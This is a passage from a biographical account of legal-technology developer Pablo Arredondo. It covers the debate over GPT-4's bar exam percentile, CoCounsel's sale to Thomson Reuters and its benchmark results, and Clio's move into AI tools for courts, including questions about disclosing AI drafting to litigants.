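OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of candidates. Both scores come from the same test, which OpenAI thanked Casetext and CodeX for conducting. The one-point difference comes from the multiple-choice part.

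The percentile caused more trouble than the score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had cited no source for it and that the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The figure does match a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the February exam have already failed in July, and they score much lower than July candidates. Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT with a Harvard law degree, compared GPT-4's score with three other groups:

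| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

His abstract gives the 48th percentile rather than the 45th among people who passed, which is one reason later accounts differ. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), for example, uses the 45th. His own conversion table puts a score of 300 at the 48th percentile and 290 at the 31st, so the 45th fits a score of 298 better.

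The July row comes from a chart of Illinois results, while the other two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The 15th percentile is the least certain number in the table. Martínez counted anyone with fewer than 135 of the 200 points for written work as having failed, and GPT-4 had 140, so it ranked near the bottom of those he counted as passing. Some candidates pass with weaker essays because they do well on multiple choice. Leaving them out probably makes GPT-4 look somewhat worse than it was, which Martínez partly conceded when he called the assumption implausible.

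He also repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6 per cent, almost exactly the original result. He did not re-mark the essays, but he criticised how the researchers had marked them. They reported no marking guide and no training in bar exam grading, and at first they knew whose answers they were reading. Even so, he accepted that the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" for GPT-4 to have failed. With 157 points from multiple choice, its average written mark would have had to fall from 4.2 to about 3.4 for its total to drop below 270, the most common pass mark. But he estimated that even a nine-point drop on the written parts would put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile of people who passed, judged on those parts alone.

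The evidence therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but not that it scored in the 90th percentile. First-time candidates are a fairer group than February's repeaters for comparing GPT-4 with future lawyers, and GPT-4 scored a little above average among them.

OpenAI declined to comment on the critique, according to Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024). The journal version of the paper lists Martínez's work in its references. In it, Katz and colleagues defend their marking as conservative and say that outside reviewers gave sample answers the same marks or higher, and that readers can judge the answers online. Arredondo said in April 2023 that GPT-4 "approached 90th percentile", and later told Stanford Law School that it scored between the 70th and 90th. The bottom of that range is close to Martínez's figure for July candidates.

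Casetext benefited from the result. On the day OpenAI announced the result, an executive at Fisher Phillips (2023) said that a top-10-per-cent score "reinforces just how incredible" CoCounsel was. But the exam tested GPT-4 alone, without Casetext's search engine or quotation checks, so it did not measure how often CoCounsel was right. The result is also dated, because models have since become far more capable than GPT-4. By 2026 Thomson Reuters was using Anthropic's technology to let CoCounsel plan and carry out whole assignments.

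Arredondo said it was the reaction of law librarians that had convinced him the advance was real. In his experience, they are very eager to find fault with legal research products, but when Casetext showed them its tool, some called it "solid".

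## Thomson Reuters, and the move to technology for courts

On 26 June 2023, less than four months after CoCounsel's launch, Thomson Reuters announced that it was buying Casetext for $650 million in cash. It completed the purchase on 17 August. Casetext had begun as a free alternative to two expensive databases, one of which was Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters already had a search engine and a far larger library of legal material, so it was probably paying mainly for CoCounsel and the people who built it.

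### Vice president for CoCounsel

Arredondo moved to Thomson Reuters with the product and became vice president for CoCounsel. According to Clio, the legal publisher ALM named him an Innovator of the Year in 2023. He continued to explain the product in talks and interviews. In 2024 he was on the programme of a New York conference on access to justice, which means getting legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

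His work in these years is harder to establish. His conference biography, the New York State Unified Court System's *Pablo Arredondo, Vice-President, Co-Counsel at Thomson Reuters*, credits him with CARA and with helping to pioneer the use of models like GPT-4 in legal practice, both of which date from before the sale. Clio's account of his career goes straight from CoCounsel's creation to his new job. His title implies a senior role in developing the product, but neither biography connects him with any particular feature that Thomson Reuters added.

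### CoCounsel against human lawyers

Casetext had launched CoCounsel without publishing an error rate. The first substantial outside test came in February 2025, when Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published the Vals Legal AI Report. Vals AI compared four legal AI tools with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks. Each vendor could choose which tasks to enter, as LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reported, and Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four. Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025) gives the results, shown here in per cent:

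| Task | CoCounsel | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 89.6 | 70.1 |
| Summarising documents | 77.2 | 50.3 |
| Building a chronology | 78.0 | 80.2 |
| Extracting data from documents | 73.2 | Below 73.2 |

The last entry is an inference. Vals found that CoCounsel beat the lawyers on three of the four tasks, and the lawyers were ahead on chronologies, so they must have scored lower on data extraction. Their 2.2-point lead on chronologies was within the test's margin of error. Casetext had held back its timeline tool in 2023 because it failed internal tests, so a rough tie with lawyers two years later was an improvement.

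CoCounsel scored highest of any tool on summarising. Harvey, CoCounsel's early rival, beat the lawyers on four tasks and matched them on chronologies.

Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* states that CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on each of the four tasks, but the chronology scores contradict this. CoCounsel's average of 79.5 per cent was at least 11 points above the lawyers' average, so the company may have mistaken a statement about the average for one about every task.

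None of the four tasks was legal research, which Vals tested separately in October 2025. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialist products and ChatGPT on 200 questions about American law, but did not include CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters had not opted in and gave no reason, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. The legal research company vLex, which Clio was then buying, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. The Vals reports show that CoCounsel was good at working with documents a lawyer had supplied, but not how often its research memos were right.

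### Departure and the Cornell project

Arredondo left Thomson Reuters at the end of 2025 to take time off and consider what to do next, LawNext reported. Harvard Law School's *Funders and Founders* (2026), a notice for a talk on 11 February 2026, still listed him as a vice president at Thomson Reuters. LawNext interviewed him that February and again in August, so its date is more reliable. The Harvard organisers probably used an older biography.

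Others were responsible for CoCounsel's later growth. On 24 February 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that one million professionals in 107 countries and territories had chosen CoCounsel. By then the company was using the name for AI tools in tax, audit and compliance as well as law, so the figure does not measure the success of the legal assistant that Arredondo helped create.

During his break, he spent several months on a project at Cornell's Legal Information Institute, which publishes legal materials free online. He used language models to annotate the code of conduct for federal judges with centuries of rabbinic, Islamic and Roman Catholic writing on judicial ethics. The code covers judges' behavior on and off the bench, such as staying impartial and avoiding even the appearance of impropriety.

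The older writings deal with many of the same problems. The code tells judges not to consider private communications from one side of a case, and the Talmud warns them not to hear one party before the other arrives. This pairing is only an illustration, but Casetext had built Parallel Search to find connections like it in court opinions.

A language model can also invent a religious source or misread a real one, so the accuracy of the annotations will depend on how well they are checked. In late August 2026 LawNext reported that the results would be published soon. Arredondo told the site that the work had deepened his appreciation of the judge's role and of how old its tensions are. He wanted designers of court software to confront those tensions rather than "wish those away".

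### Clio's business for courts

Clio had sold mainly to law firms until it hired Arredondo. His job is to establish a separate line of products for judges and courts, and he also helps shape the AI in the rest of Clio's software. He reports to the chief product officer, John Foreman, according to the Global Legal Post.

Clio attracted Arredondo partly because of its data. Its $1 billion purchase of vLex in 2025 brought it case law, court records and the descendant of Docket Alarm, a service that collects dockets, which are courts' records of everything filed and ordered in a case. Arredondo told LawNext that he had once joked with Docket Alarm's founder, Michael Sander, about wanting to steal the data. At Clio he can use it to build and test tools on real filings. CARA started from the one brief a lawyer had uploaded, and he now wants to look across "the whole genome of everything that's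 being uploaded".

#### Bridget Mary McCormack

On 21 September Clio announced a second senior appointment, saying that Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, would become general manager of its judiciary business in October. According to Legal Futures' *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026), an announcement written by Clio, she will be in charge of market and commercial strategy, while Arredondo will remain responsible for product and strategic direction.

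McCormack has judicial and administrative experience that Arredondo, who knew mostly the federal courts as a litigator, lacks. She spent nearly a decade on Michigan's highest court and ran the state's court system for four of those years. She had also helped establish a law school clinic that freed 12 wrongly convicted people during the four years she led it. Immediately before joining Clio, she headed the American Arbitration Association, which administers private alternatives to court.

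#### Learned Hand

By 10 November Clio had acquired Learned Hand, according to LawNext's (2026) notes to a podcast interview with Clio's chief executive, Jack Newton. Learned Hand already had courts as customers. Shlomo Klapper, a former law clerk at a federal appeals court, founded it to build AI for judges. Like Arredondo, he had practised at Quinn Emanuel. When LawNext asked about Klapper in August, Arredondo had dismissed the idea of a rivalry and called the two of them "Brothers in arms".

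Learned Hand's software does some of the work of a law clerk, the junior lawyer who helps a judge prepare. LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026) describes how it organises the papers in a case, flags misleading statements by lawyers, and drafts orders and bench memos. A bench memo summarises the arguments and the relevant law for a judge before a hearing. If a landlord asks a court to throw out a tenant's lawsuit, for example, a clerk would read both sides' briefs, check whether the cited cases support them, and recommend a result. The software produces a first draft of that work, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

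The Michigan Supreme Court signed a contract in August 2025 (Learned Hand, 2025), more than two years after McCormack left the court. The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country, began a pilot in February 2026. Klapper's speaker biography at Stanford Law School, *Shlomo Klapper*, describes the technology as "currently deployed" with both, and with courts in ten states. That somewhat overstates its use in Los Angeles, where a court spokesperson said in May that putting such a tool into use was still months or even years away.

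Newton said the United States has about 33,000 judges and admitted that this was a small market. He said Clio was entering it partly because of its mission and partly for the "halo effect" of having judges use its tools. The second reason could cause trouble because Clio would be serving both judges and the lawyers who argue in front of them, and it would profit if lawyers bought its software because judges used it. Courts will want to know how Clio keeps a judge's unfinished drafts separate from what it sells to those lawyers.

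Learned Hand's software is the main product Clio now has for courts. At its annual conference in Boston in October, Clio launched a document management system, a telephone service and an AI assistant that works across its platform, and announced that it had bought Page, which monitors legislation and regulation. The launches described in *Lawyers often slow to adopt new tech because they ‘ask hard questions’* (Mach, 2026) include nothing new for judges, though Arredondo had been in the job for less than two months at the time.

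### The case for "judiciary grade" tools

Arredondo begins his argument with the volume of text that courts receive. He told LawNext that "somewhere on the order of three billion tokens" would reach court dockets on a single Monday. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model divides text into, and three billion of them make a little over two billion English words. Split equally among Newton's 33,000 judges, that would be about 68,000 words each per day, the length of a short novel.

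LawNext's report gives no source for his figure, and judges do not read everything that parties file, much of which is exhibits and routine forms. But there is other evidence of the pressure on courts. The Los Angeles court receives about 1.2 million new cases a year and has nearly 600 judicial officers, according to a March 2026 release on Business Wire. That is about 2,000 cases per officer, although many must be minor.

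AI is adding to the load because it makes court papers easier to write. Arredondo cited research suggesting a double-digit percentage rise in pro se filings, those made by people without a lawyer, and said that parties with lawyers were filing more too. Newton predicted an "agentic flood" as consumers and lawyers hand more of this work to AI. Both men sell software meant to help with the load, and a rise in filings does not show how much of it AI caused. But the mechanism is plausible, because a tenant who once would have given up on a blank form can now produce a ten-page motion in minutes, which someone at the court has to read.

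Casetext had chosen not to sell CoCounsel to people without lawyers. They now have general chatbots, and judges receive the resulting filings. Arredondo told LawNext that he wanted to help courts handle the rise in pro se filings, and that he aimed to improve the administration of justice rather than simply give judges a version of the software law firms use to manage their practices.

He gave several reasons why courts could not just buy that software. Lawyers' tools are full of functions that judges do not need, such as preparing for depositions or handling mergers. Judges' needs also differ. An appeals court mostly reviews a finished record, while a trial judge manages a case as it develops, and a magistrate judge may spend much of the day on disputes about which documents the parties must hand over. Many state judges have less help than the federal judges he used to appear before. Some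 had told him they shared a clerk or had none.

He calls the standard he is aiming for "judiciary grade". Clio quoted him as saying that judicial independence, integrity, rigour and trust "have to be part of the foundation", and its announcement of his appointment added transparency and security. Neither statement included a maximum error rate or a test that a product would have to pass. That omission matters more for courts than for law firms, because an opponent or a judge may catch a lawyer's mistake, while a mistake in a ruling can stand unless someone appeals.

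When LawNext asked whether the goal was AI that replaces judges, Arredondo said, "Short answer is absolutely not," and added that he did not see the technology "fully replacing judges". The word "fully" matters because the dispute over AI in courts is mostly about partial replacement. Few people propose letting software decide cases alone, but critics worry that a judge will sign a draft written by software without thinking the case through again.

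### What litigants know

In May, CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) investigated Learned Hand's pilots in Los Angeles and Riverside counties, months before Clio bought the company. Both courts refused to say whether people suing there knew that staff might be testing the tool on their cases. The courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. Under that wording, a judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI-drafted ruling would not have to disclose that AI wrote the rest.

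The two courts used the tool differently. Under Riverside's $10,000 agreement, seven staff attorneys had access, mainly to draft research memos. The Los Angeles contract was worth about $314,000. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, said six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. A spokesperson said the tests used only motions that judges had already decided. If so, the tool could not have affected those decisions, but the contract also allowed tests on live cases.

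That contract also covered some criminal matters, including motions to exclude evidence and requests by convicted people to reopen their cases. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that an error in a criminal case could send the wrong person to prison or free a guilty one. Slayton said the court would not go beyond civil cases until its leaders were comfortable.

Two Los Angeles judges, speaking anonymously, objected to the software's possible use for petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence that they believe racial bias affected. One feared that courts would take the software's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. Klapper and Slayton denied any plan to use the tool for these petitions, although the court confirmed that the contract would permit it. Klapper said any such feature would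 need testing for bias and the court would have to help develop it. He argued that testing gave software an advantage over human judges. Learned Hand said it already tested for bias and accuracy, but it had not published results.

Courts have a reasonable case for not telling litigants about the tool. They do not normally disclose which paragraphs a law clerk drafted, because the judge signs the ruling and is responsible for all of it. The Los Angeles court said it judged the tool by the standards it applied to clerks and research attorneys. The comparison is weaker when many courts use the same software, because a flaw in it could produce the same mistake in several states, while a clerk's blind spot affects only one judge's cases. Litigants who do not know about the tool cannot look for that pattern or ask how the judge checked the draft. If courts do disclose it, though, losing parties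 might blame the software for sound rulings.

Clio has faced this question since it bought Learned Hand. When it announced Arredondo's appointment, Clio said that technology for courts must meet "rigorous standards for transparency", but it did not say whether judges should tell the parties when they use it. Arredondo told LawNext that anyone building for the judiciary had to focus on avoiding harm, "whether intended or unintended". That principle could support disclosure, but he has not publicly committed Clio to disclosure.
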